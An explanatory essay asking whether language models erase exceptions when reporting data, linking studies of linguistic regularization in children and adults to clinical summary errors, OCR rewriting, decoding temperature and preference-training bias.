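# Do language models erase exceptions when they report data?

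## What is regularization, and how would we recognize it in a report?

Regularization means producing output that is less variable than the data behind it. Linguists have observed it in learners, who often make an inconsistent language more consistent. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now copy, summarize and analyze records on a large scale, and they could regularize data in the same way. For example, a model given a column of readings with one odd value might report that all the readings were normal.

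*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from a project that monitors people with dementia at home. On one day in April 2019, a patient's systolic blood pressure reached 177 mmHg, against an upper limit of 140. A language model given that day's data wrote, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." The model's error was milder for another patient, whose pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still high just before 18:00. The summary did report high pressure, but it put the peak at a much less alarming 150 and the episode between 13:00 and 13:30.

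An exception is an item that departs from the prevailing pattern, whether it is an error in the record or a true surprise. The 177 could have come from a badly fitted cuff, but a faithful report would still include it, because a faithful report gives what the record contains, even if its writer believes some of it is wrong. The summary was clearly unfaithful, but it is harder to tell whether this was regularization, since a model may also just lose track of items in a long list of numbers.

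### Measuring lost variation

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, define regularization as the reduction or elimination of entropy in a data set. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, about which variant will come next. It is zero when every item is the same and highest when all variants are equally common. For variants v with probabilities p(v), the formula is

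H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

Their worked example uses determiners, small words like "the" and "this", from an artificial language that Hudson Kam and Newport taught to adults in a 2009 experiment. The language had four determiners, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The two more common determiners each contribute 0.52 bits of entropy and the two rarer ones 0.46 each, for a total of 1.97 bits. A learner who hears this language might then produce the four with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. That output has an entropy of 1.36 bits, so the learner has removed 0.61 bits, or 31% of the variation. A learner who kept the original proportions would have removed none. Psychologists call this frequency matching, the opposite of regularization.

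Variation can also disappear while every variant keeps its overall share. Suppose the four determiners at first go with any noun, but the learner then uses two of them only with one class of nouns and the other two only with the other class. The overall mix still has 1.97 bits of entropy. But once you know the noun's class, only 1 bit of uncertainty about the determiner remains, a drop of 49%. Ferdinand and colleagues measure this remaining uncertainty as conditional entropy. A report on machine breakdowns could lose variation in the same way if it gave the correct total number of failures but attributed them all to old machines, when new machines had failed too.

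Machine learning uses the word "regularization" in an unrelated sense, for training methods that counter overfitting. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. A later chapter, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, describes these methods as reducing the complexity of the models under consideration or applying a penalty that constrains their parameters. Linguists use the word for a relation between what a learner receives and what it produces, and a model could show that relation whether or not its training included such a penalty.

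Entropy works well for determiners, which recur all the time, but badly for a single exception like the 177. Suppose 1,000 readings include one exception, and each is labeled normal or abnormal. The labels have an entropy of about 0.011 bits per reading, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so calling every reading normal removes all the variation but lowers the entropy by only 0.011 bits. The relative drop is even smaller with the actual numbers. If the 999 normal readings are spread evenly over twenty values, the column has an entropy of about 4.33 bits, and replacing the exception with a normal value lowers it by 0.007 bits, or 0.16%. Merging the twenty normal values into ten pairs would lower it by a whole bit, even though doctors wouldn't mind losing that detail.

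The measure also doesn't depend on which value belongs to which item, so moving the 177 to a different patient leaves the column's entropy unchanged. And a summary is supposed to contain less variation than its source, so a drop in entropy alone doesn't show that the summary is faulty. To recognize regularization in a report, we therefore have to check individual items.

### Direction, legibility and disclosure

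We can tell regularization from other faults in a report by three tests: the errors fall toward the expected value more often than away from it, the model could read the exception, and the report does not disclose the change.

A consistent shift from exceptional to ordinary values rules out random error, but a single case can rarely establish one. A clerk who garbles 1% of entries at random will spoil about ten ordinary readings in the column of 1,000 and has only a 1% chance of garbling the exception. Random errors can also produce normal values. Of the 27 ways to misread one digit of 177, four (107, 117, 127 and 137) fall within the normal range of 90 to 140. One vanished 177 therefore proves very little, so experimenters have to plant many exceptions and compare how often these become normal with how often that would happen by chance.

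Words give a clearer test than numbers, because a random error rarely produces exactly the word a reader would expect. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests how vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) read editions of Ancient Greek when letters are swapped or scrambled in 5, 10 or 25% of the words. A system that follows the page will transcribe the altered words as they appear, while one that relies on its expectations about Greek will change them into real words, so its measured errors will rise as the text becomes less word-like.

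Legibility matters because when a coffee stain covers half a word, it is reasonable to guess the most likely word. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested systems on text that was fully legible. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 single-page documents, rendered the pages in clean type, and had 15 systems extract the text. They then sorted the errors on altered words into four groups: the original, unaltered word ("rewritten"), a string within two character edits of the printed form ("close"), one further off ("moderate"), and one nowhere near either form ("wrong"). Tesseract, a traditional character reader, made no "rewritten" errors on scrambled English words. For olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialized in documents, 59% of the errors were "rewritten".

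That percentage is a share of the model's errors. olmOCR-2-7B got fewer than 5% of the scrambled words wrong in any way, so it rewrote roughly 3% of them. A claim about regularization needs both the share of errors that are rewrites and the overall error rate, because a model can make few errors even if most of them are rewrites. Some vision-language models don't show this pattern. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had no rewritten words among its errors on the same pages.

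The blood pressure case has not passed the legibility test. Four fairly small text-only models reported between 0 and 2.1% of the abnormalities in the monitoring data when given the raw readings, and between 18.8 and 36.7% when given averages, minimums, maximums and flags for abnormal values instead. Shukla and colleagues attribute much of the failure on raw readings to the difficulty of aggregating long sequences of numbers, and a model that cannot find the peak in a long list has not overridden it. This difficulty is a weaker explanation for the abnormalities that were missing even when the prompt included flags. Some of those may have been counted as missing because the strict scoring required both the name of the vital sign and an explicit word for the abnormality.

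Regularization differs from open correction in that the report does not disclose it. *Edge-Optimized Deep Learning & Pattern Recognition Techniques for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025), a work on household energy data, describes sensor readings that spiked beyond any plausible range. Its author replaced each with the preceding normal reading. The changes all moved the data toward the expected value, even though the original readings were legible. But this is open correction, because the text gives the share of readings affected (1.65%), the replacement rule and the limits that define "normal". Readers can therefore object to the rule.

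A silent correction gives the reader no sign that the text was changed. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, vision-language models corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and left others. The traditional OCR system DocTR kept the old spelling, though it made ordinary recognition errors. Because the models corrected inconsistently, a historian cannot even assume that the whole transcription has modern spelling. In any copying experiment, though, a model may fail to disclose a change because the prompt leaves no room for it. Lee and colleagues asked for the "document text only", so a model that followed the instruction had nowhere to note a change.

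A correction that looks obvious can still be wrong. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a data set on cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder. A language model extracted values for it from published articles. The researchers flagged statistical outliers as likely extraction errors and checked them against the articles. Some of the flagged values matched the articles exactly.

Invention is a separate fault. A summary that mentions a fall no sensor logged has added an item that isn't in the record, whereas rewriting replaces an item that is. The two are sometimes hard to separate, because a rewritten value is also a false statement, but they need different checks. We can catch the invented fall by checking each statement in the report against the record. To catch a missing 177, we have to look for each exception in the report.

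### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model can select a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

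A setting called temperature, written τ, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The model first gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example. After "The dog chased", a model with a three-word vocabulary scores "cat" at 2.0, "ball" at 1.0 and "car" at 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. At 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86 (the paper gives 0.90). The entropy of the word choice falls from 1.22 bits to 0.65, so lowering the temperature removes nearly half of the variation. Greedy decoding removes all of it. A model could therefore learn exactly the right frequencies and still produce regularized output.

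Anyone who measures regularization over repeated answers would want to control the temperature, but often can't on the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature and the two related settings that cut off unlikely tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove temperature and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Outside researchers then have to estimate the probabilities from many repeated answers.

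Records mostly reach a model through its prompt. A model can pick up a pattern from material in the prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training), which is called in-context learning. When the model writes down the blood pressure, the probability of "177" depends both on the reading in the prompt and on habits from training, which act as a prior, an expectation held before seeing the data. Barolo warns that generation favors typical patterns and underrepresents edge cases. That is a good reason to suspect regularization in reports, but the warning applies imperfectly, because copying a number from the prompt is a much more constrained task than composing a typical answer. The low error rates on altered words suggest that models usually follow the text in the prompt even when it departs from what they expect.

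Commercial assistants also go through post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are worse at generating random numbers than their base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models can describe a distribution but tend to collapse onto a fixed answer when asked to sample from it. Raising the temperature only resamples probabilities that have already collapsed. Ferdinand and colleagues found something comparable in people. Their participants' handling of frequencies changed both as they took in the data and as they produced their own, but only the changes in production removed variation.

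## When do people make irregular data regular?

Young children learning English sometimes say "goed" or "holded", although the adults around them say "went" and "held". Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180 are irregular. A child who says "holded" has applied the general rule to one of the exceptions, an error that linguists call overregularization. Hearing the right form doesn't always help. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) reprints a conversation in which a child says that a teacher "holded the baby rabbits". The adult uses "held" in two follow-up questions, but the child keeps answering with "holded".

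Such errors are noticeable but rare. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the everyday speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, objects that overall rates would be low for most children even if they considered "goed" a genuine alternative to "went". Three closely studied children also went through periods of substantial overregularization, so a low average doesn't rule out high rates in some children at some ages.

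Marcus and colleagues explain the errors as failures of memory. A child adds -ed to an irregular verb after failing to retrieve its irregular form, which would otherwise block the -ed rule. This would explain why children make fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents use often. It also fits the finding that children use irregular forms correctly for an extended period before the first error, and that the right and wrong forms coexist afterwards. So a child who says "goed" may well know "went" but fail to retrieve it at that moment.

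### Learning from inconsistent speakers

Adults say "went" every time, so children learning English hear a consistent exception. A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon had less consistent examples to learn from. He learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his parents, who had learned it in their late teens and used its required grammatical forms inconsistently. *When learners surpass their models* (Singleton and Newport, 2004) found that Simon's signing was much more regular than his parents'. On most of the grammatical elements tested, he did as well as children who had learned from native signers.

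Simon did not always learn correct ASL, though. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) mentions that his parents mostly signed vehicles with a handshape that is not typical of ASL, and Simon used that handshape consistently. He made his parents' signing more regular by adopting its most common forms, including this incorrect one.

In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) studied the same process in the laboratory. They taught adults an invented language of 51 words over six sessions by showing them filmed scenes and playing a sentence about each. The grammar was consistent except for the determiner, which accompanied nouns 45, 60, 75 or 100% of the time, at random. When the adults then described new scenes, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them.

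Children behaved differently in a simpler version of the experiment. Seven children, all around six years old, heard the determiner with 60% of the nouns in sentences. One then used it every time, four never used it and two varied. Based on the sentences alone, the four who never used it seem to have turned the less common pattern into a rule. But the experimenters had also taught the nouns by themselves, without the determiner. If those presentations count, only 35% of the nouns came with a determiner, and the four children may have been following the more common pattern.

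In Hudson Kam and Newport's 2009 experiments, adults heard the main determiner with 60% of nouns. With the other 40%, one group heard no determiner, while other groups heard 2, 4, 8 or 16 competing determiners at random. When there were 16 competitors, each appeared only 2.5% of the time. The group with no competitors again used the main determiner about as often as they had heard it. Adults who heard two competitors used it about 70% of the time, and those who heard 16 used it almost 90% of the time. All the groups had heard the main determiner equally often, so the difference came from the number of competitors.

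Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because people can evidently learn a rare form if something in its context predicts it. Another eleven adults learned a language in which the sixteen rare determiners were just as rare, but each always went with one particular noun. These adults departed from what they had heard in 16% of noun phrases, compared with 44% for the adults who heard the same sixteen forms scattered at random, and their errors didn't favor the common determiners. If the same is true of reports, a language model should be less likely to erase an odd reading that always comes from the same sensor than odd readings scattered across sensors.

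The 2009 paper also compares 30 children with 16 adults. Half of the children appear to be the same ones as in 2005, because the counts match exactly. Of the 22 children who heard inconsistent determiners, 19 settled on a systematic pattern, whereas only 2 of 12 adults did. But only eight of those 19 children always used the main determiner. Eight others used none, one always used the same rare form, and two invented their own rules. One of these two seems to have blended two rare forms, "meg" and "te", into "me", which the child used only in sentences with an object.

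The children's mean use of the main determiner did not differ significantly from the adults', because the children who always used it and those who never did balanced each other out. Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that children match frequencies too.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

Children must also decide whether a pattern is general enough to extend to new words. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact threshold, called the Tolerance Principle. Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it for a rule that could apply to N items, e of which are exceptions. Learners extend the rule to new items if and only if

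e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than that, learners memorize the items that follow the pattern and do not generalize.

Schuler, Yang and Newport explain in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016) that the formula comes from comparing two ways of finding a word. A speaker could store every word in a list ordered by frequency and search it from the top. Or the speaker could list only the exceptions, check those first, and apply the rule to any word not on the list. A regular word then takes e steps, because the speaker must first reject all e exceptions. The theory assumes that learners choose whichever method is faster on average and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under that law, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

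With nine nouns, a search through the full list takes 9 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 3.18 steps on average. If four of the nouns are exceptions, finding an exception takes 1.92 steps on average and finding a regular noun takes 4. The average over all nine nouns is then 3.08 steps, so using the rule is slightly faster than searching the full list. With five exceptions, the average rises to 3.44 steps and the full list is faster. Yang's formula gives the same limit. Since ln 9 is about 2.2 and 9 / 2.2 is about 4.1, the rule can have at most four exceptions.

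The share of exceptions a rule can have shrinks as the number of items grows. A rule for nine nouns can have four exceptions, or 44%. Yang found 1,022 past-tense verbs in a large collection of speech addressed to children, which gives a limit of 147 exceptions, or 14%. Only 127 of the verbs were irregular, so the -ed rule is within the limit. The pattern in "sing" and "sang" is over its limit, because only three of the eight verbs ending in -ing follow it. Children very rarely extend such irregular patterns to other verbs.

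Schuler and colleagues tested the threshold with an artificial language of nine nouns. In one version, five nouns formed the plural with "ka" and the other four each had a different ending. In the other, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The "ka" nouns were always the most frequent. Fifteen children heard 72 sentences and then formed plurals of nouns they had never heard before. Those who had learned five regular nouns used "ka" on 91.7% of trials, and those who had learned three used it on 16.9%. Adults used it on 65.0% and 51.7% of trials, respectively, and the difference was not significant.

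The children's results fit the threshold well, though the two groups had only seven and eight children. The test used new nouns, so the results show only how far a rule spreads. A child could add "ka" to every new noun and still remember all four exceptions. In Yang's theory, a speaker with a rule keeps the exceptions in a list and checks it first, so adopting a rule does not by itself erase them. Exceptions disappear when the speaker fails to find them in the list, which is also how Marcus and colleagues explain "holded".

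*Productivity depends on communicative intention and accessibility, not thresholds* (Hernandez, Floyd and Goldberg, 2019) offers another explanation of the same results. The children who learned fewer regular nouns had also met more competing endings, which could have made "ka" harder to bring to mind. To separate the two explanations, Hernandez and colleagues taught 32 children, aged four to six, two small languages. In one, three of nine items took a new form, and the children never heard how to label the other six. Yang's theory requires at least five of nine items to follow the rule, so it predicts that children would not generalize. In the other language, five items took one form and the remaining four shared another, which meets Yang's threshold.

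The results contradicted the threshold. Children extended the pattern on about 94% of trials in the first language and 63% in the second. The theory might explain the first result if the children counted only the three items they had heard, though the experimenters had made them count all nine objects beforehand. That wouldn't explain the weak result in the second language. Each child gave only two answers per language, so the percentages are rough.

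Hans-Olav Enger objected more broadly in 2022 that the number of different words that follow a rule does not alone determine whether people extend it. Yang (2023) replied that the principle never made this number the only factor, and that the principle describes how frequency interacts with the rest of the grammar. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame a failed prediction on some other part of the grammar.

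The exact threshold is in doubt, but the experiments suggest that people keep exceptions more often when the exceptions resemble each other. With five regular items and four exceptions, generalization was 92% when each exception was different and 63% when all four were alike. The ages and procedures also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, the adults who heard scattered determiners also favored the main form most when the competing forms were most varied.

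### What people know and what they produce

People might regularize because of something about language or because they have a lot to keep track of. Ferdinand and colleagues separated these causes in an online experiment with 512 adults. Some participants watched marbles of two colors being drawn from a container. Others saw an object being named with two nonsense words. Each container or object appeared ten times, with its two colors or words in a ratio from 5:5 to 10:0. Some participants followed one container or object, and others followed six, mixed together.

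The participants then produced ten draws of their own for each container or named each object ten times. Ferdinand and colleagues measured how much entropy these responses had lost compared with what the participants had seen.

| What participants followed | Participants | Entropy removed | Share of variation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 192 | 0.01 bits (not significant) | close to none |
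| Marbles, six containers | 64 | 0.17 bits | 26% |
| Words, one object | 192 | 0.19 bits | 28% |
| Words, six objects | 64 | 0.36 bits | 53% |

Tracking six items instead of one removed about a quarter of the variation, as did working with words instead of marbles, and the two effects were additive. So people regularize marbles as well as words, but they do it more readily with words. The six-item tasks took over eleven minutes on average and the one-item tasks under four, so some of the effect of tracking more items could come from waning attention.

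At the end, participants moved a slider to estimate the proportions they had originally seen, which let the researchers distinguish what people had learned from what they produced. The number of items and the use of words both affected these estimates, which were noisier with six items than with one. But the estimates were not significantly more regular than the data in any of the four conditions, and with a single container of marbles they were slightly more variable. Participants' draws and namings were more regular than their own estimates in every condition, so a participant could know that a word had been used about seven times out of ten and still use it all ten times.

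This means that a language model may still have access to an exception it left out of a report. Asking the model directly about the item would be one way to check.

The result is more convincing because participants gave their estimates after producing their own, more regular series. Producing that series could have pulled the estimates toward regularity, but no such bias appeared. Ferdinand and colleagues mention another possibility, that people may use explicit knowledge when they set the slider and less accurate implicit knowledge when they choose words one at a time. If so, they may not have been overriding proportions they had in mind as they chose.

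The finding may also be limited to small amounts of data. Ferdinand and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Vouloumanos in which learners tracked fine differences in frequency in one set of words and objects but not in a more complex set. Even the simpler set was more complex than the six-item task. With enough data, people may lose the exceptions while learning the data.

Participants sometimes regularized by overusing the less common variant. They did this in 150 of the 570 series they made more regular, and were somewhat more likely to do so when that variant had appeared early on. In both word conditions, the average use of the majority variant did not change significantly, even though participants removed 28% and 53% of the variation. This regularization can therefore be measured with entropy but not by counting the majority variant. The direction still matters for whether exceptions disappear,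 because someone who reports only the rare value keeps the exception and omits the common value.

### Memory, retrieval and expectations

Newport's "less is more" hypothesis is that people regularize because their memory is limited. Learners who have trouble storing or retrieving rare forms fall back on common ones, which would explain why children regularize more than adults and why adults do so when there are sixteen determiners or six objects to follow. Experiments in which adults guess which light will flash next provide similar evidence outside language. With two lights, adults usually guess each one about as often as it flashes. Gardner found in 1957 that with three lights, they guessed the most frequent one more often than it flashed.

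If regularization came from problems storing a language in memory, making the language harder to take in should increase it. Perfors tested this in 2012 with seven ways of increasing people's mental load while they learned an artificial language, and Ferdinand and colleagues report that none had any effect. The manipulations may have been too weak, but seven null results are hard to dismiss. In contrast, Hudson Kam and Chang found in 2009 that adults regularized more when words were harder to retrieve. Together with the slider estimates, these results suggest that regularization in adults comes mainly from retrieval and production.

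The evidence on children is less consistent. Schwab and colleagues showed in 2018 that children regularized even when they knew all the forms they had heard. Hudson Kam and Newport concluded in 2009 that children recognized rare determiners that they did not produce. But in their 2005 paper, children who had heard nouns both with and without determiners rated sentences without a determiner 2.52 out of 4 on average, and sentences with the determiner in the wrong place, which they had never heard, 2.50. Adults rated the two 3.06 and 1.50. The children may not have learned that nouns could appear without a determiner, or the rating task may have been too hard for them.

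Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, show that a learner can regularize without any preference for regular languages. Their simulated learner, which they fitted to Simon's case, keeps a single number X between 0 and L. It adds 1 to X when it hears one form and subtracts 1 when it hears the other, stopping at either end of the scale. It uses the first form with probability X/L. If the source uses the first form 60% of the time, X goes up more often than down and spends most of its time near the top. In the long run, the learner uses the first form with probability

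P = 1 + (1/L) · [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

where ν is the source's share of the first form and λ = ν/(1 − ν). For a source at 60%, λ is 1.5. A learner with L = 1 just repeats the last form it heard, so it also uses the first form 60% of the time. With L = 5 the share rises to 72%, and with L = 20 to 90%. The more gradually a learner adjusts to each example, the more it regularizes.

This model shows how a simple way of learning can produce a strong tendency. It doesn't fit the adults with the sliders, because they could still report the original proportions, which the simulated learner loses by keeping only X.

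Whether people regularize also depends on what they think their task is. Someone who wants to guess right as often as possible should regularize. If one of two lights flashes 70% of the time, always choosing it gives 70% correct guesses, while matching the frequencies gives 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Hudson Kam and Newport note that people choose the more frequent light more often when experimenters ask them to focus on their score over a block of trials instead of on each guess. A reporter has a different task, because always giving the most common value would leave out every exception.

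Expectations about communication may also help explain why words lose more variation than marbles. Fehér and colleagues found in 2016 that people learning an artificial language regularized more when they communicated with a partner, and even when they only believed they had one. Also in 2016, Perfors found that people regularized more when they thought differences between labels could be typos, which would give them little reason to reproduce the unusual labels.

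## Why would a reporter replace what it sees with what it expects?

If people regularize more when they think odd labels could be typos, as Perfors found, they may be trying to work out what the writer meant. Psycholinguists describe this kind of reading as inference over a noisy channel. A writer intends one thing, errors change it on the way, and the reader reasons back from the words on the page to the intention. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* states the idea with Bayes' rule:

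P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) · P(intended)

The last term is the prior, the probability that someone would intend this sentence. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that the reader would perceive these words if someone did intend it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." This sentence can be corrected by changing "gift" to "gifts" or "are" to "is". People find several gifts for several kids somewhat more likely than one gift, which favors "gifts", but "is" may be the better correction because speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. Both factors influenced participants' corrections, and the error rates that best explained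 their choices were close to those in real speech.

Even when people only have to report what they heard, they sometimes replace it with what they expected. According to *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, listeners in background noise report a word that fits the sentence when the speaker said a similar-sounding word that doesn't. The paper's theory predicts that this happens more as the noise increases, and less when speakers are more likely to mean something strange.

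Many people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. Researchers disagree about when this correction happens. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes one view that people misunderstand the sentence as they read it, and another that they understand it correctly but make a mistake when they answer a question about it.

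### One cell and two questions

Suppose a column of readings nearly always contains 17, and one cell reads 71. A true 71 has a prior probability of 0.001. A clerk who should enter 17 types 71 with probability 0.005, but always enters a true 71 correctly. Then

P(true value is 71 | cell reads 71) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.167

or about 17%. In a column of 100,000 cells, about 100 would contain a true 71 and another 500 a mistyped 17, so only one in six of the 71s would be right.

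The best guess at the true value is therefore 17. Changing every 71 to 17 would reduce the number of wrong cells in the column from 500 to about 100, but those 100 would be all of the true exceptions.

For a report on what the record contains, only the reporter's own misreadings matter, because a 71 that the clerk typed by mistake is still a 71 in the record. About 0.6% of the cells contain 71. If the reporter mistakes a 17 for a 71 once in a million times, a cell that looks like a 71 has a 99.98% chance of being one. On a stained page, where the reporter makes that mistake once in a hundred times, the chance falls to 38%, and 17 becomes the better guess about what the record contains.

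So "17" can be the best estimate of the true value and still misreport a record that clearly shows 71. This matters most to readers who have other evidence. If a second clerk independently entered the same reading and also typed 71, the chance that 71 is correct would rise from 17% to 98%. A reader who gets two reports of "17" can't make that inference. And if each report becomes the next reporter's data, the record moves toward what the reporters expected from the start.

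### Why a language model might answer the wrong question

Nobody programs a language model to guess what a clerk meant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a similar tendency comes from training models to predict the next word. By Bayes' rule, finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as maximizing

P(input | output) · P(output)

If a task has only one right answer, the first term should be zero for every other output, and it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. But a trained model estimates the first term imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues do not suggest that models calculate the two terms separately.

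They tested the prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0. To make improbable answers, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length and shuffled the result. GPT-4 reversed a sequence of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a scrambled one. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

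In some of the examples, the errors on odd text lean toward normal text, which lower accuracy alone wouldn't show. In one task, GPT-4 had to swap each article with the word before it. Given a scrambled sentence that began "It few with it to lying", it wrote "It flew with a few kinds". In another task, it counted 29 letters as 30, which is a much more common number in text.

These models are old, and newer ones do better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found large improvements in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, though o1 was still more accurate when the text was probable. The improvement fits the theory, since a better model leaves less uncertainty for the prior to resolve.

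Models may also learn how much weight to give an unexpected word. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) tested small models on sentence openings with an unexpected last word, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". A model could predict the next word from "ate" alone, or it could ignore "ate" as a possible mistake and use only the words before it. The models' predictions were closest to a blend of the two. In artificial languages, random word substitutions in the training data made models rely more on the earlier context. The effect was small, but it suggests that a model trained on text full of typos could learn to discount surprising words.

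### How decoding can remove the exception

Suppose a model does answer the question about the true value, and so gives 71 a probability of 17% and 17 a probability of 83%. What it writes then depends on the decoding. If p is the probability of 71 at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature τ is

p(τ) = p^(1/τ) / [p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)]

At a temperature of 1, the model writes 71 in 17% of its reports. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled to sum to 1, so the share falls to 0.167² / (0.167² + 0.833²), or about 4%. Greedy decoding never produces 71, even though the model assigns it a probability of one in six.

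A low temperature is not harmful in itself. A model that answers the question about the record gives 71 a probability close to 100%, and greedy decoding reproduces it every time. But greedy decoding always picks the most likely value, so if the probability of each exception fell from 51% to 49%, a column that had kept every exception could lose them all.

Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. Suppose the model also spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over 1,000 nonsensical tokens. At a temperature of 2, the share of 71 rises only from 17% to 18%, while the nonsensical tokens get 43%. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in real models. A few options get most of the probability, followed by a long tail of mixed valid and invalid tokens. When the temperature goes up, much of the probability the top options lose goes to invalid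 tokens instead of rare valid ones.

### Do models underestimate rare text?

Exceptions could also disappear because models give rare text too little probability. This is hard to check for English, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead trained a model on web text and treated its output as the language to be learned, which let them calculate the exact probability of every sentence in that language.

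New models trained on a million of these sentences underestimated the probability of sentences they had not seen, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. Increasing the training data to as many as 30 million sentences helped at first, but the improvement leveled off. However, one of the models became almost perfectly accurate on the sentences it had trained on repeatedly, even the rarest.

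The models overestimated the probability of malformed sentences, which LeBrun and colleagues made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens. The missing probability did not go to common sentences. This weakens the argument that underestimated tails cause regularization, because a model with this fault should garble an exception more often than replace it with the usual value.

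Later work also found too much variation in base models, which have not gone through post-training. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their average surprisal (−log p) on human text. The two should match, but the entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that models occasionally produce something they rarely saw in training and then continue poorly. Larger models were not much better on ordinary prose. At the rate of improvement the paper's theory predicts for one collection of stories, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

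Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reduced the models' entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. Both tuning and a lower temperature made the models fit human text less well. The usual fixes for rambling text can therefore make it too predictable.

Nor do models always vary too little after post-training. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt coincide. For an answer with probability p(a), this collision probability is

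C = Σ p(a)²

The ratio is the models' figure divided by the figure for people, so a ratio of 2 means that a model has half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity between solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than the human programmers. Further training on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1, whether they had started above or below it. If models had a fixed bias toward uniform answers, this training should not have removed it.

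### What preference training rewards

In much post-training, raters compare or score answers, and training then makes highly rated answers more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favor familiar text, and that this typicality bias contributes to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers.

To separate familiarity from quality, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer more helpful overall when a base model considered it more probable. The paper models the reward for answer y to prompt x as

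r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is its probability under the base model. The weight α measures the bias, and it came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Without a bias, it would be zero.

Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the new model close to the old one. The ideal result of such training is then

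π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2, and the chance of writing 71 would again fall from 17% to 4%. Unlike a temperature setting, this change is built into the model.

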